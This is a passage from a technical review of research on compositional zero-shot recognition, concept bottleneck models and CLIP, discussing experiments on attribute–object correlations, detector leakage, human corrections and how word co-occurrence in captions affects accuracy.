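These results also somewhat overstate performance, because the same unseen pairs were used for tuning and testing. Atzmon and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate pairs for tuning. In the hardest version, the causal model scored 15.7% on unseen pairs, compared with 9.1% for label embedding and 6.4% for attributes as operators.

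On UT-Zappos, the gains were smaller and harder to interpret:

| Method | Unseen pairs | Seen pairs | Unseen, with only unseen pairs possible | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label embedding | 15.6 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 22.0 |
| Task-modular networks | 9.7 | 51.9 | 60.9 | 24.6 |
| Causal, no independence terms | 22.5 | 45.5 | 55.3 | 22.2 |
| Causal model | 26.6 | 39.7 | 55.4 | 23.3 |

The independence terms raised accuracy by 4.1 points on shoes from unseen pairs and lowered it by 5.8 on shoes from seen pairs. When only unseen pairs were possible answers, the gain was just 0.1. So on real photographs, the terms seem mainly to have made the model more likely to choose an unseen pair, rather than better at telling unseen pairs apart. Task-modular networks, which rewire a set of small networks for each pair, had the lowest accuracy on unseen pairs but the largest area under the curve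 of seen against unseen accuracy, so adding a constant to their scores for unseen pairs would have fixed much of the problem.

The errors depended on which half of the pair was easier to see. When the causal model got an unseen pair of coloured shapes wrong, the colour was still right in 82% of cases. When it got shoes wrong, the type was still right in 53% of cases and the material in 14%. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, found a more extreme case in videos labelled with a verb and an object. A network can often recognise a drawer from a single frame, but it needs several to recognise "opening". They trained a model on clips in which each verb nearly always came with one particular object. On new combinations the model still recognised the objects, but its accuracy on verbs fell below chance because it kept predicting the verb that usually went with the object.

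Atzmon and colleagues refused to use MIT-States. They showed people 500 of its images, each with a list of attributes the dataset pairs with that object, and only 32% of first choices matched the dataset's label. The researchers estimated the label noise at about 70%, which may be too high, since an image can fit several attributes (mouldy bread is often sliced). But a model can still lose points on MIT-States for a valid answer, and the dataset remains a standard benchmark.

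### The leakage probe in FlowComposer

Most current methods build on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. He, Li and Chen (2026), in *FlowComposer*, examined one of them, Troika, which has separate branches for the attribute, the object and the whole pair. If the branches really were separate, they reasoned, attribute features should predict the object no better than chance. They compared each branch's features with the text features of every attribute and every object, and averaged the accuracy (%) over classes:

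| Prediction | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, at random | 0.47 | 8.14 | 0.05 |
| Object, from attribute features | 3.87 | 14.9 | 2.36 |
| Object, from object features | 45.2 | 63.2 | 17.3 |
| Attribute, at random | 1.13 | 5.74 | 0.25 |
| Attribute, from object features | 6.3 | 7.69 | 2.12 |
| Attribute, from attribute features | 26.3 | 22.3 | 3.64 |

C-GQA is a larger collection of everyday scenes, with 413 attributes and 674 objects. Its object features predicted the attribute more than half as well as the attribute features did.

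The probe shows that each branch carries information about the other label, but this doesn't prove the branches are entangled, because attributes and objects are also correlated in the test images. MIT-States has 115 attributes and 800 test pairs, so each attribute occurs with about seven objects. Someone who knew only the true attribute and the list of test pairs could guess the object correctly about 14% of the time. A feature that encoded only the attribute could therefore exceed the 3.87% in the table.

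A fairer probe would hold the attribute fixed and test whether the "sliced" features of bread differ from those of tomatoes. He and colleagues did not test this, the first of the four conditions in the causal model. A chance-level result wouldn't have proved separation either, because they trained no new classifier on the features, and a trained one might have found more.

Partial separation of the branches helps, but leakage between them can also be useful. When He and colleagues removed the component that separates Troika's branches, the area under the curve fell on all three datasets, for example from 41.8 to 37.5 on UT-Zappos. Their own method, FlowComposer, uses the leaked features. It learns one transformation that moves attribute features towards the text features of the right attribute and another that does the same for objects, then combines the two with weights that depend on the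 image. Training the transformations on leaked features from the other branches too raised the area from 45.8 to 46.8 on UT-Zappos and from 23.3 to 23.5 on MIT-States.

In another of their ablations, a version that learned a single transformation for whole pairs did almost as well as the full method on seen shoes (70.0% against 71.1%), but its best accuracy on unseen ones was 60.1%, against 74.9% for the full method. Learning the attribute and the object separately evidently helps with new pairs, even if the separation is incomplete.

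### Shift by Analogy

Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, construct a visual reference for each missing pair. For a seen pair, they take the average CLIP feature of its images and subtract the CLIP feature of its name. The difference, $r$, measures how far the pictures lie from the words. For sliced bread they estimate it by analogy:

$$\tilde r_{\text{sliced bread}}=r_{\text{sliced tomato}}-r_{\text{fresh tomato}}+r_{\text{fresh bread}}$$

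The method averages over all the analogies that the seen pairs allow and adds the average to the text feature of "sliced bread". A small network then refines the result. A second reference comes from other seen states of the same object, such as burnt bread and frozen bread.

These are the best accuracies (%) on unseen pairs, closed-world first and open-world second:

| Method | C-GQA | MIT-States | UT-Zappos |
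|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 25.0 / 4.6 | 46.0 / 14.3 | 49.1 / 20.6 |
| Troika | 35.7 / 8.6 | 52.5 / 17.5 | 73.4 / 61.0 |
| Troika with FlowComposer | 40.7 / 10.2 | 53.2 / 19.0 | 74.9 / 61.2 |
| Shift by Analogy | 42.8 / 11.0 | 55.4 / 20.7 | 77.8 / 61.7 |

On MIT-States, CLIP alone accounts for 46.0 of the 55.4 points. Its training captions may well have included many of the "unseen" pairs, so these methods face an easier task than the causal model, which used no pretrained word vectors.

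The open-world drop is proportionally largest on C-GQA, where the number of possible answers increases from 6,515 to 278,362 before a filter removes implausible ones. Not all of the drop comes from learned correlations. For example, Liu and colleagues highlight a correction from "large tree" to "tall tree", although many trees are both large and tall.

The analogies contribute little. Removing them lowered the area under the curve on MIT-States from 24.3 to 24.2, while removing the same-object references lowered it to 23.9. Liu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each reference and the average image of its unseen pair. It was 0.29 for the text alone, 0.54 with the analogies, and 0.55 with the same-object references, which transfer no attribute change from other objects. Most of the improvement may therefore come from having any reference based on pictures of the right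 object.

### "Ripe" and "old"

Liu and colleagues write the difference for attribute $a$ and object $o$ as $r_{ao}=\eta_a+\xi_o+\varepsilon_{ao}$: an effect of the attribute, an effect of the object and an interaction between them. For a reference attribute $b$ and another object $p$, the analogy gives

$$\tilde r_{ao}=\eta_a+\xi_o+\varepsilon_{ap}-\varepsilon_{bp}+\varepsilon_{bo}$$

The two main effects are right, but the new pair's interaction, $\varepsilon_{ao}$, is missing. Averaging over many analogies can reduce the three stray terms if they are unrelated, but it can't recover $\varepsilon_{ao}$.

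If the same rule were applied to colour alone, it would predict that a ripe banana is red. A ripe tomato is red, and unripe tomatoes and unripe bananas are both green, so red minus green plus green gives red. The real method would probably do better, because it starts from CLIP's text feature for "ripe banana".

The causal model requires some set of "ripe" features that all ripe fruit share and that a network can estimate from the image. Ripe things can still look different, since $g$ can combine "ripe" and "banana" into yellow. A network could satisfy the independence terms on the seen pairs by learning that yellow means ripe for bananas and red means ripe for tomatoes, but it couldn't work out the colour of a ripe plum from those rules.

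"Old" is harder still. Nagarajan and Grauman note that age changes a church and a shoe in different ways, and crumbling stone and scuffed leather may share no visual feature. They also saw a sign of the problem when requiring opposite attributes to undo each other lowered accuracy on MIT-States from 9.5% to 8.8%, perhaps because ripening changes colour in ways that "unripe" doesn't simply reverse.

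Atzmon and colleagues accept this limit. They say their graph assumes that attributes and objects are distinct aspects of the world, and they give white wine, which is yellow, as an exception. Their coloured shapes satisfy the assumption because the software sets colour and shape separately. The experiment shows that the method can remove a correlation when the assumption holds, but it can't show how often the assumption holds for real attributes.

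Wu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *A Conditional Probability Framework for Compositional Zero-shot Learning*, take the opposite approach and let the object guide the attribute. Their example is "young", which looks different on a tree and on a dog. They split the probability of a pair into two factors:

$$p(o,a\mid x)=p(o\mid x)\,p(a\mid o,x)$$

The second factor is risky because it is proportional to $p(x\mid a,o)\,p(a\mid o)$, which combines what a purple cauliflower would look like with how often cauliflowers are purple in the training data. A model needs the appearance information for attributes like "ripe", but the frequency is the correlation that Atzmon and colleagues try to remove.

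Wu and colleagues also want the model to learn something about which attributes are plausible for which objects, since this helps to rule out pairs such as "striped sky". In one ablation on C-GQA, they used the names of the attributes as the guide instead of the object's visual features. The best open-world accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 6.8% to 5.7%, while accuracy on seen pairs hardly changed (38.4% against 38.6%). If the object had supplied only the training frequencies of pairs, one would expect seen pairs to benefit most. The result suggests that the model learned something about how attributes look on different objects, although it may also have learned which pairs are plausible.

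## Models that show their predicted attributes to a person

Most of the methods so far use attribute scores only to predict the class, and nobody needs to look at them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wanted people to use the scores. Their main example is a radiologist who grades arthritis from knee x-rays with a model's help. The radiologist can check whether the model detected a bone spur and, if the "spur" is only an artefact in the image, correct that score and get a new grade.

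Showing predicted attributes to a person requires each attribute detector to be more accurate than zero-shot classification does. A classifier can pick the right bird with a poor "yellow belly" detector, as linear compatibility does on CUB, but a person who sees "yellow belly: 0.95" will take it as information about the belly.

### How a correction works

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, turns the image $x$ into a score for each attribute (this literature calls attributes "concepts"). The second, $f$, predicts the class from those scores alone:

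$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Direct attribute prediction has the same two steps, but it takes $f$ from the class–attribute table, whereas the models in this section learn $f$ from labelled examples of every class. These models therefore have no unseen classes, and the correlations change only if the test images differ from the training images.

A correction, or intervention, replaces some of the scores with the right values and runs $f$ again. Suppose $f$ compares a yellow warbler (yellow belly, yellow crown) with a Scott's oriole (yellow belly, black crown). For a photograph of the oriole, $g$ gives 0.9 for "yellow belly" and, wrongly, 0.8 for "yellow crown". If $f$ adds up the matches, the warbler gets 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and the oriole gets 0.9 + (1 − 0.8) = 1.1. When someone who sees the black crown sets the "yellow crown" score to 0, the warbler's total falls to 0.9 and the oriole's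 rises to 1.9. The correction doesn't change $g$, so the next oriole may well get the same wrong score.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of $g$. Joint training fits both parts at once, minimizing the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the attribute loss. On CUB's 200 species, the error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

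On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten clinical attributes lowered the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3 on a four-grade scale. Corrections helped most after independent training, because $f$ had learned from true attribute values. In one joint model with a very small $\lambda$, correcting the attributes made the grades slightly worse, because the model's scores no longer matched the attributes they were named after and $f$ had adapted to the mismatch.

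### A bill that isn't there

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph. The model's scores for the bill's colour, length and shape stayed high, and two of the three stayed high even after they had removed the whole head.

This is only one example, but the usual accuracy figures would not reveal such a fault. If two attributes each occur in half of the images and have a correlation of $\rho$, a detector that responds only to the wrong one is still right in $(1+\rho)/2$ of the images, or 94.5% at a correlation of 0.89. The error is even smaller for rare attributes. If each occurs in a tenth of the images and the correlation is 0.8, the wrong detector errs on only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 3.6% of them. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues had an average attribute error of about 3% on CUB,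 but that doesn't show that the "yellow belly" score depends on the belly.

Many attribute pairs in CUB could be mixed up in this way. Among the most strongly correlated are blue forehead with blue crown, and yellow underparts with yellow belly (the second almost by definition, since the belly is part of the underparts). For each pair, Heidemann and colleagues compared accuracy on test images that show exactly one of the two attributes with accuracy on images that show both or neither. Accuracy was lower on the images that show exactly one when the pair had a strong positive correlation, and higher when it had a strong negative correlation. Detectors that use each other's cues would produce this pattern.

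The training labels probably make this problem worse. Because CUB's annotations are noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data are labelled "black wings", all crows get that label. So a photograph that doesn't show the belly still has a belly label, which the detector can match only by using some other part of the bird.

### Shapes that always appear together

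To control the correlations, Heidemann and colleagues generated images of simple 3D objects. Each image contained two to four objects, and the model had to detect which of six shapes were present. Size, material and colour varied at random. In each training set, two of the shapes always appeared together or not at all, while the test set had no such correlation. These are some of the accuracies (%) on the test set:

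| Pair in training | First shape | Second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| Cube and torus | 44.0 | 100.0 |
| Sphere and torus | 43.3 | 99.3 |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1 | 57.8 |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1 | 78.4 |
| Cone and torus | 67.2 | 77.5 |

A torus is a ring, and an icosphere is a ball made of flat triangles. In the first three rows, the torus detector works almost perfectly and the icosphere detector fails. The figures near 44% are consistent with an icosphere detector that has learned to detect toruses instead. If each image contains two, three or four different shapes chosen at random, "torus present" matches "icosphere present" in 44% of images. In the last two rows, both detectors seem to have learned a mixture of the two shapes.

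The failures also spread to shapes outside the pair. When cubes always came with tori, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2%, although cylinders were not correlated with either shape. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders normally share features, and that the network never learned them because it could predict the cube from the torus. Training a separate network for each shape brought accuracy on cylinders back to 98.3% but left cubes at 44.1%.

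The model did much better with weaker correlations. The torus detector was unaffected throughout, and the icosphere detector got worse only when the correlation reached about 0.9, or somewhat lower with less training data. In the two-score simulation, a correlation of 0.6 was already harmful, but the evidence there was much noisier. It is uncertain how far the better result applies to a bird's belly in a blurry photograph.

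One of the faulty models had trained on half of the data at a correlation of 0.89. Deleting the icosphere from the image revealed the model's weakness on icospheres, as did comparing images that had both shapes or neither with images that had just one. An ordinary test set with the same correlation did not reveal it.

### Giving the counterexamples more weight

Heidemann and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, which multiplies the training loss on images that contain only one of the two shapes. The results are for separate networks, each trained to detect one shape:

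| Shape detected | Companion | Correlation | Weight | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 12 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 12 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 14 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 18 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

At a correlation of 0.94, only about 3% of the images are counterexamples, or some 300 in a set of 10,000. Giving these images a weight of 14 reduces the correlation in the weighted data to about 0.4, but only by counting the same 300 images 14 times. It adds no new views of an icosphere without a torus, which is probably why accuracy stayed well below that of a model trained without the correlation. Weighting cannot help at a correlation of 1, because there are no counterexamples to weight.

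The experiment had only one correlated pair of attributes. Choosing an image's weight is much harder with CUB, where one image can be a counterexample for "yellow crown" and "yellow belly" but a typical case for a hundred other pairs. Heidemann and colleagues present the method as a first result and leave that problem open.

### Covering the tail

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether models respect locality, meaning that an attribute's score depends only on the part of the image relevant to that attribute. If a tail-colour detector respects locality, covering the tail should change its score, but covering an unrelated part should not.

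Researchers blacked out one part of the image at a time and measured how much each score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, each attribute was the presence of an object, such as a bowl or a spoon.

| Dataset | Model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
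| CUB | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On birds, it made almost no difference which part was covered. In one photograph, the tail-colour score stayed the same when the tail was completely hidden. Raman and colleagues suggest that the model infers the tail's colour from the body or head, partly because some training photographs don't show the tail.

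The small effect of covering the relevant body part is partly expected, because most attributes are absent from any given bird. Covering a tail that isn't red, for example, shouldn't change a low score for "red tail". This doesn't explain why covering an unrelated part had just as much effect. Black patches also make images look odd, but patches in an average colour gave similar results on CUB.

The concept embedding model represents each attribute as a vector, and the probabilistic one adds a measure of uncertainty. Raman and colleagues consider both promising. This seems too generous on CUB, where the models' scores hardly change whichever part of the image is covered, even the relevant one. The probabilistic model's result on COCO is better evidence of promise, since covering the relevant object had three times the effect of covering another.

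Networks can also depend on irrelevant pixels when the training data gives them no reason to, so correlation isn't the only cause of these failures. In a second test, Raman and colleagues used images with a triangle or a square at each of several fixed positions, with the shapes chosen independently. Every network detected the shapes perfectly. The researchers then searched for the change outside a shape's position that most affected the network's score for that shape. The scores moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Because such a search can produce images that no camera would take, this matters more for deliberate attacks than for ordinary use.

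Their third test compared real images that have the same label for one attribute but different labels for others, and recorded the largest difference in that attribute's score. Training on more combinations of attributes reduced this difference. With half of the available combinations, it fell to 0.06 for the artificial shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. Using fewer combinations also meant using fewer images, so some of the benefit may come from having more data.

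Raman and colleagues also prove that a detector can do well without using its own attribute at all. Suppose the model knows $s$ other facts about the image. Each of them holds in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and when it holds, it predicts the attribute correctly with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A detector that uses only these facts can then have an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

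Ten facts that each hold in 30% of images and are 95% reliable give an error of at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ = 7.8%, where the second term is the chance that none of the facts holds if they occur independently. A long list of attributes therefore gives each detector more substitutes, even though it also makes a bottleneck model more informative to read.

### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues found evidence for bottleneck models. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background that changed between training and testing. Robins, for example, might always appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, while the three bottleneck models got between 48.2% and 49.6% wrong. On the original photographs, the ordinary network had been the most accurate of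 the four.

The explanation is convincing. Each species has only one background in training, but many species share a yellow belly, so the "yellow belly" detector is trained on many backgrounds. The background therefore predicts the species much better than it predicts the attribute. It still had some influence on the attribute predictions, however. The average attribute error rose from 3% on the original photographs to about 7% on the new backgrounds, although pasting the birds onto new scenes may account for some of the increase.

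The species were the same in training and testing, so a yellow belly went with a yellow crown equally often in both. The experiment shows that attributes can protect a model from a misleading background, but it doesn't test what happens when the correlations between attributes change. Koh and colleagues write that robustness depends on the chosen attributes and the kind of shift.

Correlated attributes can even help. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, assigned a colour to each handwritten digit and varied how often the digit appeared in that colour. The accuracy of the attributes, the final answers and the answers after corrections all rose as the correlation increased. This agrees with the two-score simulation.

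### Green digits

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested models on images that reversed a correlation from the training data. The models predicted each digit's number and colour, and had to decide whether the digit was odd or even. In the training images, all odd digits were green and all even digits were red or blue. In the test images, the even digits were green.

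Their own model arranges the attributes in a causal graph and computes each one only from its direct causes. An algorithm first finds links between attributes in the training data, and a language model then removes those that make no causal sense. Here the algorithm found a link between colour and parity that did exist in the training data, and the language model correctly removed it, so parity depended only on the number.

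Before any corrections, every model failed on the reversed images, including the causal one. In all of them, the encoder, which turns images into attributes, had learned the link with colour. Correcting the colour changed nothing, presumably because the models already recognised green. Correcting the number raised the causal model's accuracy to about 90%, a larger improvement than in any other model.

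This is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who can tell the model that the digit is a 4 already knows that it is even, but the result does help locate the error. In the causal model, the step from number to parity was mostly sound, and the error came from the encoder. In the other models, the last step could also use colour, so the learned link between green and odd could still affect the prediction after the number was corrected. Training that last step more carefully on the true attributes would not have solved this, because number and colour both predicted parity perfectly in the training data, which gave no reason to prefer number.

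The remaining 10% may come from how the causal model sets its weights. Parity is a weighted sum of its causes, but another network computes the weights from the image, so colour could still have some influence.

The language model's general knowledge made up for the missing counterexamples, which worked because it is common knowledge that a number's colour doesn't determine whether it is odd. There is no such simple rule for a bird's yellow crown and yellow belly, since neither causes the other. Even a perfect graph would not correct the encoder's mistakes.

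### Relying on the scores after a change

Confident errors are the most troublesome for someone who uses such a model, because checking only the scores near 0.5 misses them. The bill scores stayed high even without a bill, and a "yellow belly" detector that has actually learned to detect yellow crowns will give just as high a score to a bird with a yellow crown and a white belly. Agreement between two detectors' scores is also weak evidence that they are correct, since both may be responding to the same patch of yellow.

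A model can give the correct final label even when its attribute scores are wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tests bottleneck models trained on attribute labels from other AI models instead of people. On face photographs, one of these models scored 0.99 out of 1 on the final label but only 0.41 on detecting the attributes. A model trained on human labels scored lower on the final label (0.95) but much higher on the attributes (0.75).

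Corrections help only if the person can judge the attribute from the image. This is realistic for a belly in plain view, but less so for a subtle sign on an x-ray. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a bottleneck model that classified invented robots was 83.9% accurate on its own. Perfect corrections of all the attributes raised its accuracy to 97.3%, but an expert's corrections raised it only to 90.6%. Nearly all of the expert's gain came from a single attribute, which raised accuracy to 89.8% when corrected alone. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that depend more on their attribute scores gain more from right corrections and lose more from wrong ones.

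*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that correlated attributes may need several corrections, so some methods save the person work by passing a correction on to related attributes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik use the attributes a person has checked to fill in similar ones the person hasn't. If someone confirms a white wing and a white body, the method raises the score for "white tail". On CUB, this improved accuracy when people had corrected between 20% and 80% of the attribute groups. However, the method relies on correlations in the training data. For a new bird with white wings and a black tail, confirming the white wings would push a correct tail score in the wrong direction.

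Removing a misleading attribute can also make a model less accurate. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a linear bottleneck model whose training pictures of beds mostly contained cats, while the test pictures contained dogs. When the researchers set the "cat" score to zero, accuracy on beds fell to 0%. The model had no other working way to recognise a bed, so it needed new training pictures, or at least new weights, to do so without the "cat" score.

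The comparison by Heidemann and colleagues is a more practical way to check the scores before anyone relies on them. It measures each detector's accuracy on reliably labeled test images in which either its attribute or a usual companion attribute appears without the other. It fails for the strongest correlations, where it would be most useful, because they leave the fewest such images. On a set of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 attribute pairs had enough images for the comparison.

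## Image–text models trained on web captions

If no furry class among AwA2's 40 seen animals is white, more photographs of the same animals won't add one, but a much larger and messier collection might. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images, and a collection that large probably contains counterexamples to almost any correlation between visible things. But CLIP still recognises objects less reliably when they appear with things they are rarely seen with.

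### Comparing a photograph with sentences

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder $\phi$ turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder $\psi$ turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of images with their captions and makes each image more similar to its own caption than to the others. If $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of the lists for image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

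$$\ln\Big(\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/T}\Big)-\frac{s_{ii}}{T}$$

plus the same expression with images and captions swapped, and training minimises the average over the batch. The constant $T$ magnifies small differences in similarity.

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a sentence written for each class, such as "a photo of an okapi", and picking the sentence with the largest dot product $\phi(x)^\top\psi(y)$ between the encoded image and the encoded sentence. If the similarity is 0.27 for "okapi" and 0.25 for "zebra", and the temperature $T$ is 0.01, the odds of okapi over zebra are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. Linear compatibility uses the same dot product, but with a row of the class–attribute table instead of an encoded sentence.

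Researchers call this zero-shot because CLIP is not given labelled images of okapis. The term is looser here than in earlier experiments, since the training captions may well have named okapis thousands of times. Xian and colleagues removed six animals from a test because the feature network had been trained on them. By that standard, hardly any common objects are unseen for CLIP.

Attributes also matter less in these models. A popular method adds a language model's description of each class to the class name. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Accuracy was 55.3% with names alone, 59.5% with names and descriptions, and only 15.5% with descriptions alone. Choosing five attributes per class by comparing them with training images raised accuracy without names to 23.8%, but this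 requires labelled images of every class.

CLIP therefore recognises a class mainly by its name and has no class–attribute table in which to look up correlations. The closest substitute is counting how often words occur together in the training captions.

### Pointwise mutual information

A raw count is misleading, because two common words will often share a caption by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

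$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose that, among 400 million captions, 400,000 contain "banana" and a million contain "breakfast". If the words were unrelated, about 1,000 captions would contain both. If 3,300 actually do, the PMI is ln 3.3 ≈ 1.2. A PMI of zero means the words co-occur as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they co-occur less often.

There is a theoretical reason to expect CLIP to depend on PMI. Training of this kind drives the dot product towards the PMI of the image and the caption, apart from an offset that doesn't affect which caption wins. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) traces this result to van den Oord and colleagues (2018). That PMI concerns whole images and whole captions, but a short derivation links it to pairs of objects. Let $y$ be the class, $e$ the appearance of the main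 object and $z$ another object in the picture. If $e$ and $z$ are unrelated among images of the same class, Bayes' rule gives the ideal score as

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid e,z)}{p(y)}=\ln p(e\mid y)+\text{PMI}(y,z)+\text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every class. The first term is the evidence from the object itself, and the second is a bonus or penalty for its company.

Suppose a picture shows a rifle with a muffin on it, and the two have a PMI of −3.9, while a rival class has a PMI of zero with the muffin. For "rifle" to win, the picture must look at least $e^{3.9}$ ≈ 50 times more like a rifle than like the rival. A clear photograph easily meets that condition, but a poor one may not. As with the blurry brown animal in the first section, the bonus is correct on average for web images but misleading for a rare combination.

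A real network only approximates the ideal score. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the training steps. It shows that when an object and a scene often appear together, training increases the similarity between the scene's image features and the object's name.

### Muffins on rifles

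Qu and Xie (2025) measured the effect in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so they used CLIP models that others had trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned images. They computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every pair among the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in its captions.

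They then chose 200,000 pairs in which one word named an ImageNet class and the other did not. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux drew the picture. CLIP then classified the ImageNet object, choosing from all the classes. It labelled a loudspeaker with melted butter dripping onto it a "joystick", but recognised a loudspeaker with a cable wrapped around it.

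Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Qu and Xie report this as a 30% relative drop, which implies accuracies of roughly 47% and 33%. Averaging the PMI over all the word pairs in the caption, rather than using only the chosen pair, widened the gap to 18 points.

The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Qu and Xie don't state what each data point represents, but each is almost certainly an average over a range of PMI values, because CLIP is either right or wrong on any one image. If PMI follows a bell curve and accuracy rises steadily with it, a 14-point gap in accuracy implies a correlation of only about 0.07 across single images. PMI therefore predicts average accuracy very well but barely helps predict whether CLIP will recognise a particular loudspeaker.

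Even common pairs have negative PMI values in the published results, because Qu and Xie divide their counts by the number of distinct words, or of word pairs, where the usual definition divides by the number of captions. Adding ln(200 million) ≈ 19.1 roughly restores the usual scale (ignoring the constants they add to avoid taking the logarithm of zero). "Breakfast" and "banana" go from −17.9 to 1.2, as in the example above, and "muffin" and "rifle" from −23.0 to −3.9. The shift is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the correlations.

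Caption words are an imperfect measure of what an image shows. One of the high-PMI examples pairs "chart" with the ImageNet class "pot pie". Qu and Xie match classes by the last word of their names, so the high value presumably comes from the phrase "pie chart". Captions also omit much of what is visible. A photograph of a banana on a breakfast table may be captioned only "breakfast". Random errors like these usually weaken a correlation, so the true dependence on co-occurrence could be stronger than measured.

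The generated images are a more serious problem. Flux also learned from existing images, so it may draw a rifle less well when the rifle has a muffin on it. CLIP would then fail because the picture is poor. Qu and Xie found the images realistic even for rare pairs, but they acknowledge the risk. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) found that image generators scored consistently lower on 113 rare pairs of concepts than on common counterparts, which is a reason to take the risk seriously.

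### Pasting objects into photographs

Qu and Xie's second experiment largely avoids this problem. They pasted a small generated object, at most a tenth of the image's size, at a random position in real ImageNet photographs. For each class, they chose objects with a range of PMI values. The main object in each picture is therefore real, and the pasted object is about as likely to cover part of it in common pairs as in rare ones.

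The correlation fell to 0.75, but a 10-point gap remained between the highest and lowest 5% of PMI values. This is the better evidence that CLIP itself depends on co-occurrence. The most convincing comparison would be to paste a common companion and then a rare one into the same photograph and count how often the answer changes.

Qu and Xie also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs edited in this way. The gap on new edited photographs shrank from 10 points to 1. But on the fully generated images, the link between PMI and accuracy was about as strong as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. They suggest that the two image sets test different aspects of the model. A simpler possibility is that CLIP learned to ignore small cut-out objects, which would not help with a generated image of butter melting over a loudspeaker.

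In the abstract of a later version of *Worse Together*, Qu and Xie call fine-tuning on a broad range of PMI values a promising strategy. Their earlier results support this only for images edited in the same way as the training images.

Most of these pairs consist of two objects. The closest test of pairing an attribute with an object is a collection of pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours by Gare and colleagues. They searched the web for 333 phrases, such as "purple lemon", and removed irrelevant results by hand. CLIP's accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary pictures and 51.3% on the unusually coloured ones, and it tended to misclassify a yellow aubergine as another yellow thing, such as a lemon. Adding selected attributes to the class names improved both figures by about 4 points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

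Colour probably doesn't account for all of the 30-point drop. The coloured set includes drawings and artificially tinted pictures, which would be harder to recognise in any colour. But it also includes ordinary combinations such as green apples, which should make the drop smaller.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data. Most earlier tests had not checked whether the training data already contained the combinations being tested. One earlier test did use new attribute–object pairs, but with generated images, whereas Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs.

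The retrieval task was to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, in two standard collections. An object counted as present in a training image only if the caption named it and an image-tagging network also detected it. A test example counted as new if each of its objects appeared in some training image but no training image contained all of them.

When CLIP had to find photographs, it did about as well on new combinations as on known ones. It did slightly worse when it had to find captions. How often it succeeded was predictable from how common the single objects were, using their geometric mean:

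$$f_{\text{avg}}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}f(o_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

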